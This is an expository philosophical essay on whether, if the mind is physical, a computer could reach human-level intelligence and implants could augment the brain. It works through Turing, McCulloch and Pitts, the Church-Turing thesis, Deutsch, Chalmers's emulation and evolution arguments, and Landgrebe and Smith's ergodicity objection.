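# Human-level machine intelligence and neural augmentation on a materialist view of mind

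## What the question asks: materialism, computation and human-level intelligence

Materialism, which philosophers also call physicalism, is the view that everything about the mind is physical or fixed by the physical. If it is true, two people who matched in every physical detail, surroundings included, would also match in what they believe and feel. Many materialists go further. They hold that the brain thinks by computing, that engineers could therefore build a machine as intelligent as a person, and that computing devices wired into a brain could extend what that brain can do. It is easy to treat all of this as one position. It is really a chain of separate claims:

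1. The mind is physical.
2. What the brain does is computable: some program could reproduce it, on a computer with enough memory and time.
3. People can obtain a suitable program and run it on hardware they are able to build.
4. Devices can join in the same processes inside a living brain.
5. Both the machine and the devices will arrive within a stated time.

A materialist can accept the first step and reject any later one. Someone who thinks that neurons exploit physical processes no computer can approximate rejects step two. Someone else might grant that the right program exists, as an undiscovered proof does, but doubt that people will ever find it or afford to run it. Step four could fail for surgical reasons, for instance if electrodes cannot reach enough cells without damaging them. Even if every step is correct, the predicted date can be wrong.

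The steps also depend on each other less than the word "chain" suggests. A machine might match people at every cognitive task by methods unlike the brain's, so human-level machines could arrive even if step two were false. A useful implant needs to exchange signals with a brain, which is much easier than reproducing one.

### From physical to computational

Step one leaves open what makes a physical state a mental state. Functionalists answer that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. On a simple version of this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. That description does not mention nerve cells, so a body built from something else could in principle be in pain, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisability. A materialist can deny this possibility and identify pain with a particular kind of activity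 in living tissue.

Computationalism is the view that thinking is computation carried out by the brain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind, computational theories of* (1998) calls it the most influential form of functionalism and describes the mind as roughly the brain's software. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as a cluster of positions. On the classical version, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed in the 1970s, the brain manipulates symbols that combine much as words do. On the connectionist version, the brain is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience, and a single idea may be a pattern of activity across many units. On either version, the same mental computation could run in neurons or in silicon. Some critics doubt on empirical grounds that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that different physical systems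 can have the same mental state. If they are right, that also counts against computationalism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* says that the first task for computationalists is to explain what "computes" means when applied to a mind. The same encyclopedia's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) observes that, in ordinary speech, calculators compute and rocks do not. But if a thing computes whenever some mapping links its physical states to the steps of a program, then a wall probably computes too, because it has so many molecular states, and the claim that the brain computes is uninformative. One reply, the mechanistic account, counts a system as computing only if its parts are organised to manipulate some physical property by a step-by-step procedure. In a brain, that property might be the rate or timing of nerve impulses. On this account,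 computationalism is an empirical claim about biology that could turn out false.

### A small computation

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the standard model of computation in 1936. He had in mind the human clerks, then called "computers", who did arithmetic by rote. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines what the machine writes, where the head moves and which state comes next.

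A machine that adds one to a binary number needs a single working state and three rules. The head starts on the rightmost digit.

| Symbol under the head | Machine writes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Head moves one square left; the rules apply again |
| 0 | 1 | Machine stops |
| blank | 1 | Machine stops |

To add one to 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left. It changes the next 1 to 0, moves left again, changes the 0 there to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve, and no step required an understanding of what a number is.

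Turing also showed how to write a machine's rules on the tape itself, so that one "universal" machine can do the work of any other. The philosophers Colombo and Piccinini explain in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that today's digital computers are more efficient versions of that machine. Turing also proved that most mathematical functions, even those over whole numbers, cannot be computed by any Turing machine. Step two is therefore a substantive claim, because calling the brain's activity computable places it in a small class of processes to which it might not belong.

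### Neurons as logic units

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young mathematician, were the first to connect Turing's machines explicitly with the mind. Their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) starts from the finding that a neuron either sends a full impulse or sends none. They could therefore treat "this neuron is firing" as a statement that is true or false at any moment, and a network of neurons as a piece of logic.

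They made five assumptions. A neuron fires fully or not at all. To fire, it needs a fixed number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) to be active at about the same time. The only delay that matters is at the synapse. One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing. The wiring never changes.

Given these, a neuron that fires when either of two inputs is active computes OR, and a neuron that needs both computes AND. If one input excites and the other inhibits, the neuron computes "A and not B". With these units and a simple delay, McCulloch and Pitts showed how to build a network for any logical expression about past inputs, so long as the expression is false when every input is silent. (Nothing in such a network without loops can fire unprompted.)

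Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can produce a feeling of heat, while a longer touch produces only cold. Let *H* and *C* stand for activity in a heat receptor and a cold receptor, and count time *t* in synaptic delays. The two sensations are then:

- heat at *t* = *H*(*t*−1) OR [*C*(*t*−3) AND NOT *C*(*t*−2)]
- cold at *t* = *C*(*t*−2) AND *C*(*t*−1)

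A touch that activates the cold receptor for only one time step never satisfies the second formula, but it satisfies the first formula three steps later, and the person feels heat. A touch that lasts two steps or more satisfies the second formula, and the person feels cold without feeling heat first. About five idealised neurons are enough to reproduce this small quirk of human perception.

The fifth assumption, that the network's structure does not change, is false of any animal that learns. McCulloch and Pitts knew this and showed that a fixed network with loops could behave in the same way as one that learns, but they warned that this formal equivalence was not a factual explanation. They regarded learning in a real nervous system as a lasting change that can survive sleep, convulsions and coma. They also stated that a network with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute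 exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They inferred that a Turing machine can compute any number an organism can. This inference holds for organisms built from the model's units, but for real organisms it assumes that whatever the model leaves out makes no difference to what they can compute.

Near the end of their paper, they remark that many different networks can produce the same behaviour. This bears on step three because it means no sample of a person's behaviour can show which network is in their brain, so anyone who wants to copy the brain's own program has to examine the brain itself.

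### Three claims that share a name

People often cite the Church-Turing thesis when they argue that a computer could think. Those arguments involve at least three claims, and only one is well established.

According to the mathematical thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions, without insight or ingenuity. Logicians have tried to define this kind of rote procedure precisely in several very different ways, and every attempt has produced the same class of functions. There is little doubt about the thesis. But it applies only to a person following written instructions, and a brain does much more than that.

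The physical Church-Turing thesis is far stronger. It says that a computer can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy, given the system's laws and starting state. It doesn't promise exact simulation, because continuous quantities can take values that a digital machine cannot represent exactly. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. If the thesis is true, step two follows, since a brain is a finite physical system. The 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) treats the thesis as an open question. Genuine physical randomness might be a counterexample. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published another possible counterexample in 1981. They showed that a wave can obey an ordinary equation of physics and start from a computable state, yet evolve in a way that no Turing machine can track.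 Nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible, and the result gives no reason to think that brains contain one.

Computationalism, the third claim, does not follow from either of the others. If the physical thesis is true, the weather can be simulated as well as the brain, but simulating a storm does not show that the storm is computing. Computationalism does not imply the physical thesis either, since brains could be computers even if some exotic physical system could not be simulated.

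Even people who know the subject well confuse the Church-Turing thesis with the claim that a computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives the example of the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain. The entry objects that Church's and Turing's own arguments do not support this conclusion. A related mistake, which the philosopher Jack Copeland calls the Church-Turing fallacy, is to derive computationalism from the mathematical thesis. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to a 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science recalls being astonished to find the fallacy in the printed version of their own entry on artificial intelligence. A computer may well be able to simulate the brain, but showing this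 requires evidence about physics or neurons, which a theorem about Turing machines cannot supply. An earlier edition of the Stanford entry left open whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that no rote procedure can calculate.

### What counts as human-level

The phrase "human-level intelligence" has at least three definitions in use, and they disagree about actual machines.

The oldest definition of human-level intelligence is conversational. A machine qualifies if people who talk with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. Turing predicted in 1950 that computers would regularly pass for human within a few decades. A second definition is based on breadth, meaning how many human cognitive tasks the machine can attempt, and how well it does them. A third is economic, and a machine meets it if it could do most of the jobs that people do, to the standard an employer would expect.

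In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), the science journalist Musser distinguishes generality from level of ability, which these definitions mix. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues on that basis that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived when machines acquired language. On his view, those early models count as AGI because they were general, yet they would not have fooled anyone for long in conversation. Conversely, a program could chat convincingly for an hour and still be unable to keep a firm's accounts for a month, which requires remembering, checking its work and noticing when a supplier has changed its prices.

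This is why informed people can disagree about whether the same systems have already passed the threshold. Musser reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems lack essential faculties. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than current models do, which adds a condition about how a machine acquires its abilities.

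For the five-step argument, the most useful definition of human-level intelligence is the ability to perform about as well as people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. This is a stricter standard than passing for human in a chat. It also avoids making intelligence depend on which jobs an economy contains, some of which require manual work.

All of these definitions concern performance, and none requires the machine to be conscious, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the machine. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat intelligence and consciousness as independent in principle, but note that many proposed signs of consciousness overlap with the features a generally intelligent system needs. A materialist can therefore expect human-level machines and deny that they would be conscious. Searle, best known for his Chinese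 room argument, held such a position. On his view, biological naturalism, consciousness is physical but depends on properties of living tissue that running a program does not supply.

### Restoring and augmenting

Step four concerns brain-computer interfaces, devices that record neural activity and turn it into commands, or that stimulate neurons to convey information from outside. They can be used for neural restoration, which returns a function lost to injury or disease, or for neural augmentation, which raises a healthy person's abilities above their normal level.

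An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that if implants that carry out neural computations can restore movement, perception and speech to patients, computing technologies "may well turn humans into cyborgs". Restoring these functions is evidence that a device can exchange useful signals with a living brain. Whether the device can also enhance a brain that is working normally is a further question, because success would then mean exceeding normal function rather than restoring it.

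The difference depends on the baseline, and the hardware may be identical. Suppose an implant lets a paralysed woman type thirty words a minute by attempting to move her fingers. That is a large gain for her, but the same implant, working equally well, would not augment an office worker who already types sixty words a minute by hand.

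## The argument that a physical mind can be reproduced by a machine

The case for human-level machines begins with the idea that one machine can do another's work. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) put aside the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, and asked whether a digital computer could do well in an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion binary digits of memory would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

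Much of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" answers objections, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. His friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, said that Turing meant the paper more as propaganda than as deep philosophy. But it does contain one positive argument, based on his universal machine of 1936. A table of rules can describe any machine that moves through a finite number of distinct states, so a computer with enough memory and speed can mimic it. The table may be enormous, since even the number of possible states of the computer then running at Manchester has about 50,000 digits.

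Turing (1951) argued in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May, that a computer can replace any machine that takes in data and prints out results, though it cannot replace a bulldozer. If a brain is such a machine, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. The comparison suits intelligence fairly well, because a brain contributes a pattern of signals to a conversation, and a computer can produce those too.

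### Turing's replies to his critics

Turing himself had proved that computers have limits. For every digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there is a yes-or-no question that it will answer wrongly or never answer. The question describes a machine, in a way that depends on the computer being questioned, and asks whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. A critic might take this result, or Kurt Gödel's related theorem of 1931, as proof that human minds have a power that machines lack.

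Turing replied that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, since another may answer the same question correctly. So the theorem alone does not separate people from machines, though Turing did not prove that people have the same limits.

In a second objection, made in a 1949 lecture, a professor named Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the difficulty with a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination in which the examiner asks a sonnet's author why "a summer's day" could not be "a winter's day",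 and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If a machine could keep up answers of that quality, he doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss it as an easy contrivance. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think the mystery had to be solved before his question could be answered. That is right if the question is about performance, but his reply gives no reason to believe that the machine feels anything.

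The third objection matters most for simulation. The nervous system is not a machine with a finite list of distinct states. The size of a nerve impulse can vary continuously, and Turing granted that a small error about the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. So it might seem that no digital machine could mimic a nervous system. His answer used the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what an analyser would type, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, it might choose at random from five values:

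| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 5% |
| 3.13 | 15% |
| 3.14 | 55% |
| 3.15 | 19% |
| 3.16 | 6% |

An interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart. Turing now required only outputs that the original might well have produced, rather than the same output. That is enough for human-level intelligence, since two equally intelligent people don't give identical answers either.

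### The brain as a physical system

Later writers replaced Turing's tables with physics. Their simulation argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. Therefore a computer can simulate the brain, and so reproduce its behaviour.

A materialist will accept the first premise. The second is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which Deutsch stated in a very strict form in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that anyone could experiment on. By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system, because every result would have the same probability in both. The computer must also work by finite means, which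 means that each step changes only a finite part of it, according to a finite rule.

If classical physics were true, a Turing machine would fail this test because classical quantities vary continuously, which is the continuity objection again. Deutsch responded by describing a universal quantum computer and showing that it passes the test for any real system with a finite number of states.

Deutsch's proof uses the fact that no real system is completely isolated or at absolute zero, so its surroundings always disturb it a little at random. The quantum computer can run processes that come as close as anyone likes to a given target without necessarily matching it, and it can choose among them at random. Suppose someone has two biased coins, one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that does so 60 per cent of the time. If they randomly pick the first coin for a third of the throws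 and the second for the rest, they get heads exactly half the time, but no mixture of the two gives heads every time. In the same way, the computer can match a noisy process exactly by mixing processes, but it can only approximate a process with no noise.

To support the claim that a brain has a finite number of states, Deutsch cited a result from black hole physics, which he treated as probable, that a region with surface area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a surface of a tenth of a square metre, large enough to enclose a brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸. The proof requires only that the number of states be finite, though this limit is far too large to be of practical help.

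Deutsch left open whether nature obeys his principle. In *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, the computer scientist Nielsen (2015) favoured the weaker, approximate version, with the added condition that a quantum computer can do the simulation efficiently. At the time, nobody had deduced even this version from the laws of physics. Physicists had shown how to simulate some simple quantum field theories, but not the full Standard Model of particle physics. Nielsen thought the situation was less clear for general relativity, and physicists still have no agreed theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics.

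These gaps are more serious for Deutsch's principle than for the argument about brains, because there is no sign that thinking depends on black holes or the first moments of the universe. The argument needs only the claim that a computer can approximate the chemistry and electricity of warm tissue, which is much weaker than the principle and harder to doubt. The argument also does not depend on quantum computers. Deutsch's machine computes no whole-number function that a Turing machine cannot, and according to Nielsen the advantage of quantum computers is speed. If the brain relied on quantum effects that ordinary computers simulate very slowly, reproducing a mind by machine would still be possible but much less practical.

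To reproduce a brain's behaviour, a simulation would also need input and would have to run fast enough. A brain does little that anyone would call intelligent without signals from a body and a world, so the programmers would have to simulate those as well or connect the program to real sensors. A program that took a year to simulate one second of brain activity would reach the right outputs, but nobody could hold a conversation with it.

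### How accurate the simulation has to be

Small errors in an approximate simulation can grow. Turing observed that moving an electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If brains are similarly sensitive, an approximate simulation of a woman's brain will not predict the word she says at noon tomorrow.

The usual answer is that brains also make small errors. Their warmth keeps their molecules in constant random motion. The channels that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane open and close partly by chance, and synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. People recognise faces and finish sentences anyway. Reliable thinking therefore cannot depend on differences smaller than this noise, because the noise would obscure them. If a simulation's errors are smaller still, it differs from the brain by less than the brain varies from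 one occasion to the next. The simulation may not produce the word the woman actually says at noon, but it will produce one she could easily have said.

This argument is persuasive, but "smaller than the noise" is not quite a sufficient condition. Random disturbances partly cancel out, while an error that always goes in the same direction accumulates. Take some quantity in the brain that nothing holds in place, and suppose that noise moves it up or down at random by about σ every millisecond. After *n* milliseconds the typical total movement is σ√*n*. A simulation that errs by ε in the same direction every millisecond will be wrong by *n*ε. The error overtakes the noise when

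*n* = (σ/ε)²

If ε is one per cent of σ, this happens after 10,000 milliseconds, or ten seconds.

Two things can keep the rounding error below the noise for longer. The first is feedback, which pulls many quantities in a brain back towards a normal level and which a good simulation would include. The second is extra precision. Each additional binary digit halves a rounding error, so the simulation lasts four times as long before the error exceeds the noise, and ten more digits turn the ten seconds into about four months. Extra digits reduce only rounding error, though, so they will not help if the programmers have left out a process that matters or measured a connection wrongly. The noise argument shows that finite precision is no barrier to simulating a brain, provided that the model is otherwise right.

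Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, survey objections based on the idea that brains do something essentially analog. They note that the exact timing of nerve impulses may carry information in some cases, such as smell, and that no general method is known for approximating the solutions of arbitrary differential equations on a digital computer. They consider it an open question whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot. Timing by itself is not much of an obstacle, since a program can record the time of an impulse far more finely than a noisy neuron could respond to it. The noise argument rules out any power that depends on infinitely fine detail.

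Noise does not rule out every device that could compute more than a Turing machine. A little noise would not affect a device that flashed a green or red light to answer questions no Turing machine can answer, and Deutsch pointed out that logic does not forbid such a device. Anyone who thinks the brain contains one needs evidence, and the fact that neurons are analog is not evidence.

### Chalmers's argument from emulation

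The philosopher David Chalmers turned the possibility of simulation into a prediction. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. He gives two arguments that there will be AI, as the first stage of a longer argument that machines will eventually far surpass people. The emulation argument goes as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
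2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here means a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ appear to do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries, so the claim is much more modest than many predictions about AI.

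Chalmers supports the second premise with two arguments. The first is that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a simulation at that level would emulate any machine. The second is that people steadily learn more about biological machines and get better at simulating them, with no apparent limit. Only the second argument concerns what people will be able to do, and it is an extrapolation. Since nobody proposes to track every particle in a brain, the premise in practice requires a coarser level of description, perhaps neurons and their synapses, that captures what matters and that instruments can measure. The noise argument gives some reason to expect such a level, because much of the finest detail can make no reliable difference, but it doesn't identify which level that is.

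The third premise follows almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by a system's outputs and its dispositions to produce them. This lets him set aside the objection, made by Searle and the philosopher Ned Block, that a perfect imitation might have no mind. (Chalmers himself thinks it would have one, a view he has defended by imagining chips that replace neurons one by one.) The word "approximate" still poses some difficulty, because an emulation would have to be accurate in the respects on which skill depends. A person with severe concussion behaves approximately as they did before, yet may be unable to follow an argument.

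Some critics deny that the brain is the kind of machine a computer can emulate. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer. If the brain exploits some exotic physical process, engineers could build an artificial system that does the same. This reply supports the claim that people can build an intelligent artefact, but not the stronger claim that a program could make it intelligent.

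### Chalmers's argument from evolution

His other argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution has no foresight and needed no intelligence to begin with. People can plan, so they ought to reach the same result much faster.

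Turing had drawn a similar comparison in 1950. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people might write a program for the imitation game in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to write a simple program like a child's mind and then educate it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to heredity, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a success because his teaching method was too unorthodox.

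The two arguments depend on different assumptions. The emulation argument requires copying a brain, so it fails if people can never find out enough about what is inside one. The evolutionary argument requires no knowledge of neurons, and the resulting machine might be quite unlike a brain. But it assumes that a search guided by intelligence can match what a blind search achieved, and it would be weakened if evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Such luck would not affect the emulation argument, because billions of brains now exist to study, however unlikely they were to appear.

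It is hard to judge from the human case how lucky evolution was to produce intelligence. Suppose that intelligence arises on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in a trillion trillion. In a large enough universe it will arise somewhere either way, and any creatures who ask about it will live where it did. Its appearance on Earth therefore does little to show which rate is right. Some theorists reply that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This rule would restore much of the argument's force, but it is controversial.

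Evidence from other animals is less affected by this problem. Crows and octopuses solve unfamiliar problems, and their ancestors separated from those of humans long before any of them had a large brain. Modest flexible intelligence has therefore apparently evolved more than once. The further step to human-level ability has happened only once, as far as anyone knows, and could still have been a fluke.

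Scale is another weakness of the second premise. Evolution acted on an immense number of organisms at once, over hundreds of millions of years, in a real environment that tested them without anyone's effort. Foresight greatly helps engineers who can tell which changes are improvements, but it helps much less when they can find out only by building the system and waiting. Chalmers acknowledges that a sceptic could appeal to luck, or to a history too complex to duplicate, and claims only a prima facie case. He also concedes that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He doubts that direct programming will succeed, but still considers machine learning and artificial evolution possible routes.

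Even if the evolutionary argument succeeds, it does not show that intelligence can run on a digital computer, because evolution produced intelligence in biological tissue. Someone who believes that brains use a process no program can approximate could accept both premises and expect the first artificial intelligence to be grown from biological tissue.

### From possible to achievable

Both of Chalmers's conclusions include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, lack of desire, and active prevention. He does not count everything that might prevent the outcome as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost trivial. The philosopher Prinz (2013) stresses how much the qualification matters to Chalmers's larger conclusion about superintelligence, because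 the likelihood of the outcome depends on how likely the defeaters are.

Resource limits are difficult to classify. Suppose that emulating one brain would take more electricity than the world generates. One could say that people lack the capacity to do it, which makes the second premise of the emulation argument false. Or one could say that they have the capacity and that the power shortage is a defeater, which leaves the argument intact but makes its conclusion much less interesting. Chalmers notes that resource limits might count as either and thinks that this matters little for his purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether such machines will exist.

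The simulation argument and Chalmers's arguments also have different kinds of conclusion. If the simulation argument is sound, it is possible in principle for a program to make a computer behave as a brain does. Chalmers concludes that people will be able to produce AI within centuries. That is a claim about human ability, and it does not follow from the existence of such a program.

A program can exist in principle and still be impossible to write. A lookup table for conversation is an extreme example. A five-minute typed conversation might run to 1,000 characters. With thirty characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible conversations of that length. A table that listed a sensible human reply at every point in each conversation would be finite, and a very simple program could use it to play Turing's game. So there is certainly a program that would pass a five-minute test. Nobody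 will ever write it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, far too few to store the table.

The brain shows that a far more compact arrangement is possible, but someone still has to find it. Observing the brain's behaviour may not be enough, because different networks can produce the same behaviour, as McCulloch and Pitts noted. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Looking inside the brain may not be enough either. Landgrebe and Smith, themselves materialists, deny in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that anyone could ever obtain the model and starting state that a simulation requires.

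Deutsch, for example, is certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible but is much less impressed by progress towards it. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, written before today's AI systems, he said that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, but that nobody was close to knowing how brains do what they do. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the claim that AGI is inevitable but very hard.

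Deutsch needs another premise to get from "possible" to "inevitable". He supplied it in an interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, where he said that only the laws of physics put insuperable obstacles in the way of creating knowledge. If that is true, and the laws permit a program for general intelligence, people can eventually find it. But this premise is a claim about human inquiry that does not follow from the universality of computation, and it sets no limit on how long the search might take. Chalmers did give a timeframe in 2010, when he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

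## Materialists who say a computer cannot reach human-level intelligence

Four arguments against the possibility of human-level machines start from materialism. Only Penrose argues that the brain's activity is not computable. The others accept that a suitable program may exist, but argue that people cannot obtain it or lack the resources to run it.

### Minds that nobody can model

In a book first published in 2022 (second edition 2025), Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They call their position "nomological monism" and describe it as a version of strict materialism. On this view, the mind is a physical process, but mathematics cannot describe it well enough for anyone to program it.

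Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no computer, however fast, will reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately. They hold that human intelligence comes from a "complex" system, whose parts depend on one another and on context. Energy keeps flowing through such a system, so it never settles into equilibrium, and it evolves, so even the set of variables needed to describe it may change. A mechanical watch is only complicated, because a watchmaker can write down equations for it. Organisms are complex in this sense, and they say inanimate nature is too.

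They accept that people can model such systems in part. Large language models, for example, capture most of the syntax of a language. But they think intelligence requires the whole system to be working, because intoxication and psychiatric illness impair intelligence so badly. That inference is weak. Cutting one wire can silence a radio, but an engineer can receive the same broadcast without copying every part of that radio.

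Campero and colleagues describe an earlier version of the argument, in which the mind depends on chaotic interactions between brain, body and environment, while digital computers suppress chaos by design. In the more cautious version of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that a computer could calculate a complex system's behaviour if someone knew its equations and starting conditions, but they claim that nobody can find these out. To simulate one brain exactly, a physicist would have to specify the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that exchange energy and information with them.

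Nobody will build a model that complete, but this matters only if every route to a thinking machine requires one. Landgrebe and Smith rely on a property called ergodicity to argue that coarser models must fail too.

### A gamble that is good on average

A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average across all possible histories. For a quantity *X* that varies over time, this means that

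lim (*T*→∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the time average, which an observer gets by following one history for longer and longer. The right side is the ensemble average, taken over all the histories the process might have had. For example, rolling one die 6,000 times and rolling 6,000 dice once will both give an average near 3.5. Mathematicians call a process ergodic if its possible states do not divide into separate regions that a history can never leave, and this condition guarantees that the two averages are equal. Landgrebe and Smith's own example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so a long enough record of one molecule describes them all.

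Their example of a process without this property is a gamble from the work of Ole Peters on economics. In each round a player's entire wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Four players who start with £100 and between them meet every possible result of two rounds end up as follows:

| First round | Second round | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| ×1.5 | ×1.5 | £225 |
| ×1.5 | ×0.6 | £90 |
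| ×0.6 | ×1.5 | £90 |
| ×0.6 | ×0.6 | £36 |

Their average wealth has risen to £110.25, yet three of the four have lost money. The average across players grows each round by a factor of

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

or 5 per cent. A single player who goes on playing will meet the two multipliers about equally often, so that player's wealth changes by a typical factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

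which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, while the middle player has about 52 pence. Roughly one player in seven is still ahead at that point, but after 1,000 rounds only about one in 7,000 is. A few immense fortunes keep the average high.

### From the gamble to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith then turn to how programs learn from examples. Training adjusts a program *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

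(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is an input, *yᵢ* is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far the program's answer is from it. Developers use this average to estimate how often the program will go wrong in use. The estimate is reliable if the training examples and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common after training as it was before. If the distribution changes, a program that did very well in training may fail badly. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world it deals with are both non-ergodic, and conclude that later cases will always fall partly outside the training distribution and that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

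Landgrebe and Smith use the same reasoning against people who cite the universal approximation theorem, according to which a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. They accept the theorem but point out that it does not show that training will find the right network. It also assumes a fixed range of inputs and a stable function to approximate, while real situations are open-ended. These objections are fair, since the theorem shows only that a network could represent the right behaviour if that behaviour is stable.

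It is harder to accept that non-ergodic processes are unlearnable, because the gamble itself is a counterexample. Its rule never changes, so a program that watched a few hundred rounds would know both multipliers and have a good estimate of the odds, and could use these to work out a sensible policy. A player could, for example, stake only a quarter of their wealth in each round. Their wealth would then be multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9, and since √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006, it would typically grow by about 0.6 per cent a round. The process is still non-ergodic, but anyone who has learned the rule can cope with it.

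Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this. They say that the gamble is too simple to generalise, because real complex systems lack its recurrent patterns. But their argument then depends on this lack of patterns, which the definition of non-ergodicity does not imply. Everyday life also has many patterns, such as grammar, which changes slowly, and gravity, which does not change. A machine might fail where there are no patterns, but people often fail there too.

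Having no guarantee of success is also different from being unable to succeed. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no statistical guarantee of driving well in Naples, where the distribution of events on the road is different, but most such drivers manage after some initial difficulty.

### Predicting a person or coping as well as one

Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. This is true, but it does not rule out human-level intelligence, because a human engineer also follows one trajectory and cannot forecast an open environment. A simulation that followed a path the engineer might have taken, and solved the problems she would have solved, would be as intelligent as she is. A machine has to perform about as well as people, but it does not have to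 predict what any particular person will do.

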